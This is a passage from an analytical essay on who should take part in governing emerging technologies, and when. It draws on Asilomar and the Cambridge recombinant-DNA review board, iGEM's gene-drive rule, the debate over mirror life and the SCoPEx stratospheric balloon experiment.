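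Rogers-Hayden (2007) notes in *Moving engagement upstream* that late engagement may serve only token purposes, intentionally or not. Wilsdon and Willis add that talk of engagement can backfire unless participants can see that their involvement changed something.

Their example of a better approach was the Royal Society's year-long inquiry into nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), which reported in July 2004. Its working group included an environmentalist, a social scientist and a consumer champion as equals with professors of physics, medicine and chemistry. Earlier inquiries would usually have called such people only to give evidence, but here they helped decide what the report should recommend. Other people still decided what to do about nanotechnology, and none of the three was an ordinary layperson.

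One objection to involving the public this early is that people cannot judge a technology that doesn't exist yet. While the ministry is choosing what to fund, the bacterium exists only as a description in a grant application, so a villager's opinion of it will depend heavily on how the organiser describes it. The OECD accepts that early technologies can seem abstract and may not feel relevant or urgent to people, which makes it hard to recruit participants.

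People can still judge a technology's purposes and who would control it. Neither the villager nor the ministry can estimate at this point how often soil bacteria swap genes. But even before there is a working bacterium, she can say whether farmers should be free to reuse the seed, who ought to pay if the stream is contaminated, and whether public money should go to a product that one firm will own. In a German exercise that the OECD describes, the public sent in more than 14,000 questions that they wanted science to answer. Scientists and a selected group of citizens discussed the consolidated list, other citizens commented online, and policymakers and researchers received the final report in November 2022. The number of questions is good evidence that people have views about what research is for, but the OECD gives no evidence that research budgets changed as a result.

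The reply justifies asking people about aims, ownership and conditions in the first year, but not about whether the bacterium is safe. Purposes and owners also change. A fertiliser manufacturer may buy the seed company, for example, and would have different plans for a product that makes fertiliser unnecessary. An early approval is therefore more useful with conditions attached, such as "provided that public plant breeders can use the method", and the ministry should ask people again if a condition is no longer met.

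The results of engagement also depend on the question people are asked. The OECD advises organisers to frame early engagement around social goals, since people relate to these more easily than to laboratory techniques. But nearly everybody will agree that farmers should spend less on fertiliser, and a company could easily present this as support for an engineered microbe. It would be fairer to present the microbe alongside better crop rotation and more precise spreading of ordinary fertiliser, and ask people which they would pay for.

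A ministry also can't afford to hold a public meeting about every early project, most of which come to nothing. Fiorino reports that Reich would reserve deliberation for decisions closely tied to social values or likely to have important effects on future generations. A ministry could apply that test to whole funding programmes instead of single grants.

Demos itself soon became less sure. Its earlier pamphlet was rather confident and its follow-up report much more uncertain in tone, according to *Uncertainties about public engagement*, a post on the Soft Machines blog. The follow-up quoted a British poll in which 86 per cent of people thought that science made a good contribution to society, up five points on an earlier figure. If public confidence in science was not collapsing, the case for involving the public early can't rest on repairing that confidence, but better decisions and the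 rights of the people affected still support it.

### Widening the circle with the problem

Organizers who start early must still decide how many people to invite. In the 2000s, Ortwin Renn, a German sociologist, and the International Risk Governance Council, a Swiss-based body that advises on risk, developed an approach in which the number depends on the kind of problem. In *Inclusive Risk Governance*, Renn and Schweizer (2008) start from what they describe as a normative belief that the best way to bring knowledge and values together is to involve the people who can contribute them. An easy problem needs few contributors, and more are included as the problem becomes harder.

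1. Simple. A tank of the bacterium leaks because a seal has worn out. Everyone agrees on the cause and the remedy, so the agency's staff and the people who run the tank can deal with it.
2. Complex. Fish are dying in the stream, and the bacterium, a drought and a sewage works are all plausible causes. The agency brings in outside scientists to separate them.
3. Uncertain. Nobody can yet say whether the bacterium will pass its new genes to other species over thirty years. More expertise won't settle how much caution this deserves, so companies, farmers and other affected groups join in to weigh too much caution against too little.
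4. Contested. Some people object to releasing engineered life into the soil even if it proves harmless, while others think it wrong to withhold cheaper food. Renn calls such problems ambiguous. They turn on values, so the wider public joins.

The scheme's advantage is that it avoids involving more people than a problem requires. Replacing a seal doesn't require a citizens' panel, and convening one would use up goodwill that the agency may need later. The scheme's weakness is that it depends on how problems are classified. The seed company could describe the villagers' objection to engineered life as a scientific uncertainty about gene transfer, and the circle of participants would then stop one step short of the public. Someone other than the developer should therefore have a say in the classification.

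Renn's scheme sorts by kind of problem rather than by stage, and the ministry might face all four of these problems in the same week. But the scheme also affects timing, because an emerging technology is usually most uncertain and most open to dispute when it is young. An agency that followed the scheme would often begin with the widest range of participants, involve fewer as the facts came in, and bring more back if an unexpected side effect appeared in the rivers. The common practice is nearly the reverse, with specialists starting and everyone else invited at the end.

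### Schemes that sort by stage

Several published schemes match participants to stages. The OECD's work on anticipatory governance, which means steering a technology before its effects arrive, divides engagement by purpose. Activities that build people's capacity to take part, such as training for scientists and journalists, run throughout the process. Communication and consultation tend to come before or during research planning. Joint construction, in which outsiders help make the technology, comes during development, such as when engineers build prototypes or test them at scale.

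The OECD's examples fit these timings loosely. It lists patient groups helping to set a research agenda as one form of joint construction, which is about as early as participation can happen. An earlier OECD chapter by Winickoff and Pfotenhauer matches tools to stages instead. In their scheme, citizens help to set research priorities, users and other members of the public try the technology in test beds under real conditions, and a mix of groups works on design and technical standards. They say that who should take part, how and when depends heavily on context. That is fair, but a ministry organizing a meeting needs more definite guidance.

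Jauhar and colleagues, working at an Indian legal think tank and a research centre at IIT Madras, divide the life of an AI system into design, development and deployment. Their scheme for participatory AI suggests an hourglass pattern. Participation is wide during design, when people can still ask whether a problem needs a technical solution at all. It narrows to technical experts during development, then widens again at deployment, when users and other affected people report what goes wrong.

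The political theorist Jon Elster originally proposed the hourglass for writing constitutions. The public takes part at the beginning and the end, and in the middle a closed assembly deliberates and compromises. Jauhar and colleagues warn against pushing the analogy too far, and their reason for the narrow middle is more practical than Elster's. They argue that teaching non-specialists enough to comment on the details may take more time and money than their comments are worth.

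Jauhar and colleagues also allow an exception when developers turn raw data into features that a computer can use. Much of a system's bias can enter at this point, so they would immediately hear non-experts who know something crucial about it, even if the hourglass would leave them out. In deciding who joins a stage, they rank urgency first, expertise second and power last, though they concede that powerful groups will probably get in anyway. In the wheat project, too, whether to build a genetic off-switch looks like a technical matter for the greenhouse team, but it determines whether the village can ever get rid of the bacterium, so someone inside the project has to notice when a technical choice affects everyone.

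In the one consultation that Jauhar and colleagues held, a participant thought the whole mapping was a mistake because organisers can't know in advance which stage a person's information will matter to. The answer was that the mapping is guidance and project managers can depart from it. That's reasonable, but it also allows a manager to depart from the mapping just to avoid an awkward meeting.

Woods-Robinson, Abeynayaka and colleagues (2025), in *Controversy and consensus*, discuss life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. They organised their workshops as debates on six motions, one of which was that assessments of emerging technologies should involve diverse stakeholders early and throughout. Their diagram of who contributes when places scientists, engineers and funders at the early stages, analysts and policymakers in the middle,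 and community members and environmental groups later on.

Woods-Robinson and colleagues call that diagram illustrative, so it doesn't show that experts agree communities should wait their turn. They say they reached no consensus on the order in which groups should act, but they did agree that community members can take part throughout. When they polled conference audiences, the votes on all six motions split almost evenly.

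Their arguments for and against early involvement are more useful than the diagram. Involving local people early can change what an assessment measures. In a switch from natural gas to burning plant material, for instance, neighbours might care more about air quality than about the climate. But a technology without a settled use has no obvious community, so organisers end up choosing whoever is easy to find, often people with money and institutional connections. Engagement can also burden poor communities that get little in return, and its results may arrive after the decision. Some assessments, such as a firm's internal check on its own emissions, may not need outside participants at all.

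All three approaches leave room for non-specialists before a project's aims are settled and bring in users or affected people once the technology is in real use. None treats a single meeting as enough. They differ on the development stage in between. The OECD wants outsiders to help with prototypes, and mentions a study that identified 17 strategies for doing this with medical devices, whereas Jauhar and colleagues would mostly leave development to experts. This difference may come partly from the technologies. A patient can pick up a prototype inhaler and say that the button is too stiff, but can't try out the internal workings of a prediction algorithm in the same way. Secrecy also matters. Jauhar and colleagues worry that a malicious participant could learn enough about an AI system to attack it, and the same worry would be much greater for a dangerous microbe.

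The evidence for all this is thin. The OECD relies on a broad literature and many examples chosen to show what is possible. Woods-Robinson and colleagues report the views of experienced practitioners, mostly in North America. Jauhar and colleagues rely on an analogy, their own consultation, and one respondent's remark in a Finnish study that people should take part at the start and again once a system is in use. Nobody in this group compared projects that followed a scheme with similar projects that didn't. The schemes also aren't fully independent, since Winickoff and Pfotenhauer cite Wilsdon and Willis. Their agreement is a reason to try early and repeated participation, but it doesn't come close to showing that such participation works.

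Jauhar and colleagues found almost no guidance on what should happen to people's comments once they are collected. They quote researchers who found that planners "had a hard time explaining how the input was handled once gathered". Developers can put options to a vote, or they can sort the comments and act on some of them. Either way, they keep a good deal of power because they write the options or do the sorting.

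### A provisional table

The table below applies Fiorino's reasons, and the points on which the schemes agree, to the fourteen groups with a stake in a technology. No one has tested this synthesis, but cases such as recombinant DNA and gene drives can show where it fails.

Most of the entries in the table follow three rules. People who carry out a stage or are accountable for it share in its decisions. People whom a stage could seriously harm share in its decisions or hold a veto, if their numbers allow it. People who only have useful knowledge are consulted, and everyone else is informed. The exception is that anyone who finds a serious fault should get a hearing at once, at any stage and regardless of their entry in the table.

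| Group | Aims and funding | Research and publication | Testing | Release | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Consulted | Share | Share | Consulted | Consulted |
| Research funders | Share | Share | Consulted | Informed | Informed |
| Universities | Consulted | Veto | Share | Informed | Informed |
| Publishers | Informed | Share | Informed | Informed | Informed |
| Companies | Share | Share | Share | Share | Share |
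| Investors | Share | Informed | Informed | Consulted | Informed |
| Employees | Informed | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted |
| Regulators | Consulted | Consulted | Veto | Veto | Veto |
| Armed forces | Consulted | Consulted | Informed | Consulted | Consulted |
| Insurers | Informed | Informed | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted |
| Users | Consulted | Consulted | Share | Consulted | Consulted |
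| Host communities | Consulted | Consulted | Veto | Consulted | Consulted |
| Campaign groups | Consulted | Informed | Consulted | Consulted | Consulted |
| Laypeople | Share | Informed | Informed | Consulted | Consulted |

Some of these entries are much less well supported than others. Laypeople share decisions about aims only when the money is public, because a company spending its own money owes them less. Before anyone has picked a site, "host communities" can only mean places similar to the likely sites. A university can veto only work in its own laboratories.

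The host community's veto over testing is the most debatable entry, because it lets a few hundred people block something that might help millions. There is precedent for it, though. Jauhar and colleagues cite an Indian land law that requires the consent of 80% of affected families for some acquisitions for private companies, a threshold that keeps one household from deciding for everyone. A veto is also easier to justify for a trial than for release. If one village refuses a trial, the team can ask another. Once the wheat is on sale across the country, there are thousands of host communities, and giving each a veto would amount to a ban.

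The table also works only if a failed trial would do its damage near the plot. For a bacterium that could ruin crops across continents, "informed" would be too limited a role for everyone who lives further away.

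## Choosing aims, funding and carrying out research

Under the provisional scheme, laypeople help choose the aims of publicly funded research, but are only kept informed once the research starts. Researchers, funders, universities and publishers keep most control until somebody wants to test the technology outdoors. That may be fine if they notice dangers in time and act on them. Two episodes half a century apart, over recombinant DNA and mirror life, are good tests of how well they do this.

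### Who can stop an experiment

A researcher can stop an experiment before anyone else can, because at first nobody else knows it is possible. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was working towards a mirror cell but stopped once she understood the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*. Her decision bound only her own laboratory, and holding back a whole field takes agreement among people who are competing for credit.

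In 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard learned how hard it is to keep dangerous research secret, as *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts. He asked colleagues to stop publishing their findings on nuclear fission, but they refused because they wanted the credit. He then proposed that they submit papers as usual, to establish who had discovered what, and that editors hold back the dangerous ones until it was safe to publish. Some journals agreed, but in Leningrad the physicist Igor Kurchatov noticed that papers on fission had become scarce in the *Physical Review*. He took this as confirmation that fission could make a weapon, and pressed Moscow harder to take the possibility seriously.

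Journals also act late, because a paper reaches an editor only after somebody has done the experiment. In 2011 researchers altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass between ferrets. *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (Nathan and Hyams, 2022) describes how publication came to a halt after the press wrote of a doomsday virus and some scientists raised concerns, but by then the altered virus existed. Conferences can set milder requirements. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring authors to describe the ethical side of their work and its likely effects on society. This might make authors think about those issues, but it doesn't prevent publication.

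Funders can act before an experiment begins. The ferret work led to a pause in funding for such research in 2014, but that pause has since ended. On 28 July 2026 the US government went further and released a policy that bans federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means work that could make a biological agent more harmful and so seriously damage society. *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, describes the policy as government-wide. The policy text, *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), includes the creation of mirror organisms in the ban. A borderline project can still get federal money if an independent review body finds that it falls outside the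 ban.

A funder's refusal affects only people who need its money. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out that the policy is not a general ban on privately funded work, and that stopping all such research would require a new law. In *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious-disease experts told Infection Control Today that the restrictions could leave the country less ready for the next outbreak.

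Universities should know what research their laboratories are doing. A new federal policy requires those that take federal money for the life sciences to check all their projects in that field, including ones already under way, and to train researchers every year. They must also monitor some work that no federal agency pays for, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its eligibility for funding for up to five years. The monitoring requirement lets a public funder see some privately funded projects at universities that want to keep their grants, but it does not cover companies that have their own laboratories and no grants.

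Suppliers get less attention. A company that makes DNA to order can refuse a customer, but the industry's screening consortium is largely voluntary and covers only about 80 per cent of orders, according to people whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed. *Mirror Life Threats*, from the security non-profit NTI, recommends identifying everyone who controls a step that dangerous research needs, including funders, reviewers, suppliers and publishers, and getting them to enforce the same limits. This is sensible because each control has gaps. But it does not settle who should set the limits, and most of the people who understand the work well enough to propose them are the researchers themselves.

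### What researchers think about governing themselves

Nathan and Hyams interviewed fifteen researchers and technologists in universities, companies and civil society for thirty to eighty minutes each. About half worked on AI and half on biotechnology. Four fifths were in the United States and the rest in the European Union, and more than a third were at the top of their field. Nathan and Hyams found them through colleagues and then through the interviewees' contacts, and recruited more people to fill gaps in seniority, subject, location and gender. They grouped the responses under four themes.

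Many interviewees preferred research to thinking about how to govern it, which Nathan and Hyams call the engineering mindset. One senior AI researcher found policy "boring and distressing" and would rather not think about it at all. Most of the interviewees who had views on policy saw themselves as exceptions among indifferent colleagues, and their worries were often about a neighbouring field. One, who had watched DNA companies develop norms for screening orders, was amazed that protein design had nothing similar. Nathan and Hyams use the term "Collingridge misalignment" for this pattern, in which the people who could still change a technology easily tend not to use that influence and the people who worry about it work on something else.

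The second theme was self-government, by which interviewees meant government by scientists. Several thought it inevitable because only people at the cutting edge understand the issues. An AI researcher said it was the only governance happening in the field, and a leading biologist complained that biologists couldn't get anyone else to govern them. Interviewees hardly used the word "stakeholder" or anything like it. Nathan and Hyams asked one researcher about governance by everyone subject to a technology. The researcher was in favour but struggled to see how it could work.

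Third, interviewees explained behaviour mainly by incentives. A DNA company screens its orders partly because it would be ruined if a customer used its product to release a deadly virus. High salaries for technical work draw good problem-solvers away from policy. But interviewees rarely faulted the incentives of their own universities. When pressed for something that might make AI safer at this early stage, a senior academic who also worked in industry hesitated, then suggested regulating big tech. One synthetic biologist doubted that journals could do much, since editors would disagree about what was dangerous and strict rules would send papers to journals that cared less.

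The last theme, norms and persuasion, covers everything incentives do not. Interviewees thought a prominent disaster would quickly change scientific culture. One said that research into predicting what a DNA sequence will do would make screening much better, but that funders neglect it because other projects are "sexier". A few said that effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had kept people interested in governance.

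Fifteen people are too few to show how common any of these attitudes is, and Nathan and Hyams do not claim that they are representative. The AI industry has also grown enormously since the interviews. People who agree to talk about governance are probably more interested in it than average, so the interviews probably understate indifference. But much of the evidence for indifference is what interviewees said about their colleagues, and Nathan and Hyams allow that scientists may care more than they admit to one another. The interviews are still a fair reason not to rely on a project's own members to raise concerns. If the people who worry mostly work in neighbouring fields, giving them a formal role in one another's projects would help.

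### A rule for student gene drives

iGEM, an annual competition in which student teams engineer organisms, has a rule of roughly this kind. It came about because of a mistake, which Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2022), in *iGEM and Gene Drives*, describe candidly. iGEM's safety committee had discussed gene drives in 2015 and assumed that it had several years to write a policy. Eleven months after a key paper showed that gene drives could work in yeast, a team from the University of Minnesota arrived at the 2016 finals having tried to build one.

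The students had been fairly careful. They had designed a second genetic change to reverse the first, and leading researchers did not think the project dangerous. But none of the people responsible for reviewing it had noticed that it was a gene drive. A certified safety professional had read the team's form and flagged nothing. The university's biosafety office did not require teams to report gene drives, and nobody had told it about this one. The team was using yeast, and the usual checks looked for things like pathogens and invasive species. The provisional scheme gives a university a veto over research in its own laboratories, but the university can't use it effectively without knowing what to look for.

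iGEM then adopted a rule that no team may work on a gene drive without a special exception. To get one, the students and their faculty adviser must join a call with at least two outsiders, including a senior researcher who has done gene-drive work and a current or former regulator who knows the subject. The outsiders review the plans and suggest changes, and the safety committee then decides. Teams must declare any such plans themselves, and iGEM can disqualify a team that hides them. No project of any kind may release an organism.

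The two outsiders have complementary knowledge, since the researcher knows how gene drives fail and the regulator knows which precautions teams forget. Neither gets credit if the project succeeds. Involving them takes only an afternoon or so of their time.

As of 2022, there was no evidence that the call improves projects. Six teams declared gene-drive projects in 2017 and 2018, but the committee found that none of them was building a gene drive. No team declared one after iGEM tightened its definition for 2019. Millett and colleagues, two of whom work for the iGEM Foundation, suggest that the extra paperwork may have put teams off. iGEM might welcome such a deterrent, but its advice has never been tried on a real gene drive.

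The rule also depends on a very small group of experts. iGEM has consulted George Church and Kevin Esvelt. Both had built gene drives before the Minnesota students tried to, and both later signed the warning about mirror life. Millett and colleagues point out that relying on so few people can't work for a whole country, and that one of them might be wrong. They also want people whom gene drives could affect to have a say. iGEM asks teams to think about these people, but doesn't include any of them in the compulsory call.

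### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford showed that enzymes could join pieces of DNA from different sources. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer then showed that bacteria would copy the recombined DNA. Biologists worried that a dangerous bacterium might gain resistance to antibiotics, or that a harmless one might acquire genes that cause cancer. Unlike building the atomic bomb, this work needed only benchtop equipment in ordinary laboratories, many in the middle of cities.

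Researchers raised the alarm themselves. After hearing about the new results at a 1973 conference, some of them wrote to the heads of the US national academies to ask for a study of the hazards (Sundaram, 2023, *Existential Risk and Science Governance*). Berg and colleagues then published a second letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until a conference could discuss them. Nothing had gone wrong at this point, and Berg later recalled that there were no data either showing a health risk or ruling one out. As far as anyone can tell, researchers observed the moratorium, even though it delayed work they thought worthwhile.

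About 150 molecular biologists attended the three-day conference at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 1975, along with a few non-practising lawyers, one bioethicist, and a few journalists who could not report freely. No one there represented the people who lived near the laboratories.

The biologists agreed to match the strictness of containment to the estimated danger of each experiment and to develop safer organisms to work with. They also agreed to keep deferring the most worrying experiments, such as those using DNA from disease-causing organisms. In June 1976 these recommendations became the core of official guidelines for researchers with NIH funding.

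The agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. The historian Charles Weiner criticises the organisers for treating recombinant DNA as a technical problem with a technical solution, and so excluding the purposes of the research and its possible abuse. Sundaram adds that the scientists might have been trying to prevent stricter rules from outside. Both points are fair, but neither makes the containment rules bad. Molecular biologists were well suited to deciding which experiments needed a sealed cabinet, but much less suited to deciding whether anybody should ever alter human genes.

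Asilomar may also be hard to repeat. Some of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees doubted that such an agreement could happen today. One thought that because recombinant DNA turned out to be quite safe, biologists had wrongly concluded that there had been nothing to worry about.

### The review board in Cambridge

On the evening NIH released its guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a special hearing on recombinant DNA research in the city, which is home to Harvard and MIT. He told the professors present to speak in plain English. He said the public should take a major role in the debate because, whatever the research produced, "all of us stand to be affected by the outcome". His reasoning is very close to the all-affected principle.

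A new body, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, had to agree on rules that would satisfy the city council. If the board failed, the city could ban the research completely. According to Issues in Science and Technology, local scientists and physicians worked on the rules with officials and other concerned citizens. The board met in public twice a week throughout the autumn of 1976. Harvard and MIT scientists explained their plans to non-specialists, and the board held public debates on rival safety proposals.

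The city eventually allowed the research on stricter terms than NIH's. Residents had called for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, neither of which the federal guidelines required. The council passed the ordinance in February 1977, two years after Asilomar and about eight months after the mayor's hearing. Civic groups in Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley and several other university towns also worked out their own rules instead of simply copying the federal guidelines.

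The laypeople added a way to check that laboratories followed the rules, which neighbors would obviously want but a biologist who trusts her colleagues might not think of. They do not seem to have found a biological danger that the scientists had missed, and nobody can point to an accident that the inspections prevented. The ordinance also closed part of the gap left by a funder's conditions, because it covered research within the city limits whoever paid for it, not just the work of people with NIH grants.

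At Asilomar the scientists had to satisfy one another, but in Cambridge they had to convince people who could say no. The board there concluded that the "inner circles of the scientific establishment" should not weigh the risks and benefits. Still, the public took part mostly at the research stage. The choice to fund the work had been made long before Cambridge debated how to do it safely. Accounts of the board describe arguments about safety, with little sign that it discussed gene therapy or biological warfare, which had been excluded from discussion at Asilomar.

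The strongest claim made for Cambridge's rules is that they were good for business. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) reports that industry challenged the ordinances in court and lost, and that the biotechnology company Biogen then chose Cambridge for its pilot plant because the rules were clear and consistent. The city later became the world's leading centre of biotechnology. But Ann Arbor and Princeton also wrote rules, and neither became a comparable centre. Having Harvard and MIT nearby surely mattered more. The history is good evidence against the fear that involving residents would drive research away, but it only weakly supports the claim that their involvement attracted research.

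The Cambridge case shows a fault in the provisional scheme, under which host communities are consulted during research but can veto only testing. Where the research itself could harm a laboratory's neighbours, they should have a veto from the time the laboratory starts work.

### What mirror life is

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life almost always uses just one. Its proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. In theory it would work just like its natural counterpart, because its parts would still fit one another.

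A mirror bacterium's molecules would not fit ours, and much of biology depends on molecules fitting together. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape, and the viruses that kill bacteria recognise their hosts in the same way. Most antibiotics have a handedness, so they would probably do little to a mirror bacterium. It would have less to eat because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness for it, but some nutrients have none. The fear is that it could infect people, animals and crops and spread through soil and water with little to stop it.

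Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and the usual estimate is that it would take another 10 to 30 years. Chemists are making larger mirror molecules and biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from non-living parts, and both lines of research lead towards it. In 2026 a team at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell that copied its own genome and divided for a few generations, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, written in The Straits Times by co-hosts of a conference on the subject. Someone trying to make a mirror cell could learn a lot from this work, although the synthetic cell was neither a mirror cell nor properly alive.

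Mirror molecules on their own are useful and cannot reproduce. The body breaks them down slowly, which makes them attractive as drugs. One of them, etelcalcetide, treats dialysis patients whose parathyroid glands are overactive.

### How people joined the mirror life debate

Scientists first warned about mirror organisms in 1992, in the journal *Science*, and told anyone thinking of making one to consider it carefully before starting. The warning evidently didn't deter funders. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", as Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror*. The European Commission and China's national science foundation also funded work on mirror biological systems.

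The warning that funders heeded appeared in *Science* in December 2024, as an earlier one had, alongside a 299-page technical report. It had 38 authors, including Adamala and others who had once hoped to make mirror life themselves. That may be one reason funders listened, since it is difficult to dismiss people who argue against their own research. In slides from April 2025, *Mirror life* (2025), members of the group say that nobody should fund or carry out research whose goal is mirror life or the key technologies for it. They add that no containment is safe from deliberate misuse, because somebody could repeat the method without the safeguards.

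The table shows who joined the debate and when.

| When | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Synthetic biologists, immunologists, ecologists and biosecurity experts | Published the warning |
| February 2025 | Participants at a biotechnology conference marking fifty years since Asilomar | Signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks |
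| June 2025 | The Institut Pasteur in Paris | Held a two-day conference on the risks |
| Autumn 2025 | Engineers and policymakers in Manchester; biosafety officers, ethicists and congressional staff in Washington | Discussed safeguards |
| October and November 2025 | Funders | UKRI, Britain's public research funder, listed mirror biology as open to misuse; the US organisation Renaissance Philanthropy explained why it would not fund work towards mirror organisms |
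| By February 2026 | UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium |
| March 2026 | The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | Called the risks "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum |
| July 2026 | The US government | Banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms |
| September 2026 | Researchers, funders and policymakers in Singapore | Met to work on recommendations |

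The national funding ban came about nineteen months after the warning in a journal, which is quick. Funders have unusually strong influence here because the slides suggest that even a $500 million to $1 billion effort to create mirror life would need more than ten years, and few people can spend that much unnoticed. This influence may not last. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the UN board expects continued progress to make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, so more kinds of people might try. There is still no binding global ban, and much private money remains outside the rules.

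### Where scientists disagree

Hardly anybody defends making a mirror bacterium. Scientists who have reservations mostly question how certain the danger is, or how much other research a ban should cover. The prediction that mirror bacteria would evade immune systems is less certain than the one about antibiotics. Some researchers point out that glycans, sugar chains that help the immune system tell the body's own cells from foreign ones, already vary in handedness across species. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, wants laboratories to test this with experiments that would not help anyone make a mirror organism. Some claims, such as how one would fare in the wild, cannot be confirmed without making it, which would be too dangerous.

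The sharper dispute is over research that could lead to a mirror cell. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome could make mirror drugs far more easily, but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Fady would rather nobody built one, but he could accept its use outside cells if its makers never put it into a living or synthetic cell. People in medicine and biotechnology worry about losing valuable treatments. The Washington workshop discussed "evidence gates", technical milestones at which work would pause for a fresh review. This seems better than trying to draw a single line now.

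The same workshop polled its 125 or so participants. When asked how risky it would be to create mirror life, 36 per cent didn't know, 34 per cent said very or extremely risky, and nobody said that it carried no risk. Only 27 per cent supported prohibiting research aimed at creating mirror organisms at this stage, while 31 per cent were opposed and 42 per cent were unsure. However, 80 per cent agreed that governments should already be considering regulation. Gillum and colleagues list as a point of consensus that efforts to create mirror organisms should not go ahead, so perhaps many participants wanted researchers to hold back without wanting a law. The poll gives much less support for a ban than the statements from scientific bodies might suggest, but it was only a show of hands at one meeting.

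### When laypeople were heard

Scientists were the first to discuss mirror life, followed by funders, ethicists and international advisers, and then a government. Laypeople could read about it in the newspapers, and the Washington workshop called for structured public engagement, but neither amounts to consulting them. The published accounts of these meetings don't describe any panel of laypeople, although someone may have held one elsewhere.

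Much of the discussion has also gone through one organisation. People who wrote the warning convene meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a small non-profit supported by a few science philanthropies. It helped to pay for the Washington workshop and asked the US National Academies to hold another, whose proceedings appeared as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Somebody has to organise meetings, and the fund says that it wants a broad discussion. But Berg's group had a similar role before Asilomar, and people who raise an alarm tend to invite others who think about the problem in similar terms.

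Cambridge got its review board because it had laboratories, neighbours who were worried about them, and a mayor with power over both. No town yet has a mirror bacterium nearby, so no mayor has a reason to call a hearing, and if the warning is right, waiting until a town has one would be disastrous. In the wheat case, villagers who miss the funding decision can still speak before the field trial. A mirror bacterium should never reach a field trial, so people who would normally be heard at testing or release can only be heard during research.

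Laypeople might not change the main conclusion. If mirror life offers almost no benefit and might kill on a vast scale, a panel of laypeople would probably reject it quickly. They would have more to contribute on mirror ribosomes, where somebody has to decide how much extra danger to accept for better drugs. Dialysis patients might have strong views on that, and so might people who will never need such a drug but would share the risk.

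## Testing, release and wide use

Nobody should ever test a mirror bacterium outdoors, but most technologies eventually leave the laboratory, and the risk then falls on different people. While the wheat bacterium stays in a sealed greenhouse, an accident would mostly affect the staff, who chose the job and know what is in the tanks. Once the team spreads it over a field, the risk falls on households beside a particular stream, who did not choose to take it. An organiser can at least find these people and consult them, which is rarely possible while a project is still an idea.

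Companies and regulators also become more important, because companies have a product to sell and regulators can refuse to license it. But much of what the regulator knows comes from the applicant. *Responsible Learning About Risks Arising from Emerging Biotechnologies* (Bouchaut and Asveld, 2021) draws on interviews with nine people about Dutch permits for laboratory work with genetically modified organisms. When an application contains something new, the government's GMO office can forbid the experiment, demand tighter containment or ask for a different design. Its staff don't generally run experiments, so they rely partly on what the researchers tell them. One doctoral researcher recalled, "I just had to present it and prove that nothing dangerous is happening here". Bouchaut and Asveld conclude that the rules make researchers responsible for preventing risks but not for investigating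 uncertain ones. Nine interviews about contained laboratory work are weak evidence about releases into open fields, but regulators probably depend on developers even more there, because there is more to find out.

By this point the developer has also spent a lot of money. This shouldn't affect the decision, since granting a licence won't bring the money back, but the seed company's managers, its lenders and the town that wants the new factory will all press for approval. According to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), Indigenous peoples have learned that when strong economic interests are involved, consultation often means hearing what others have already decided. They therefore tend to say no early when in doubt, before anyone can use the money already spent as an argument. They did this in 2021 over a balloon flight in northern Sweden.

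### A balloon flight in northern Sweden

SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, was a project of the Harvard professors Frank Keutsch and David Keith to study how reflective particles behave in the stratosphere. One proposed form of solar geoengineering would spread such particles there, much as a large volcanic eruption does. According to the Keutsch Group, a balloon would carry instruments up about 20 kilometres and release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of material, probably calcium carbonate, an ingredient in toothpaste. Propellers would mix it into a plume about a kilometre long, and the balloon would then move through the plume, taking measurements. If the team used sulphate instead, it would release less than an airliner does in a minute of flight.

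The team wanted to improve the computer models that scientists use to estimate the risks of solar geoengineering, including the risk to the ozone layer. They warned that existing models might be making the technology look too good.

In 2019 Harvard appointed an outside advisory committee, one of the first bodies to govern a planned experiment of this kind. The committee developed a framework of five reviews, covering engineering safety, scientific merit, finances, legal compliance and engagement with society. The team promised not to fly without the committee's recommendation. But the project was already several years old, so the committee couldn't influence choices the team had already made. A former chair recalls in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024) that outsiders saw the committee as an afterthought, and that some accused it of existing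 only to justify the project.

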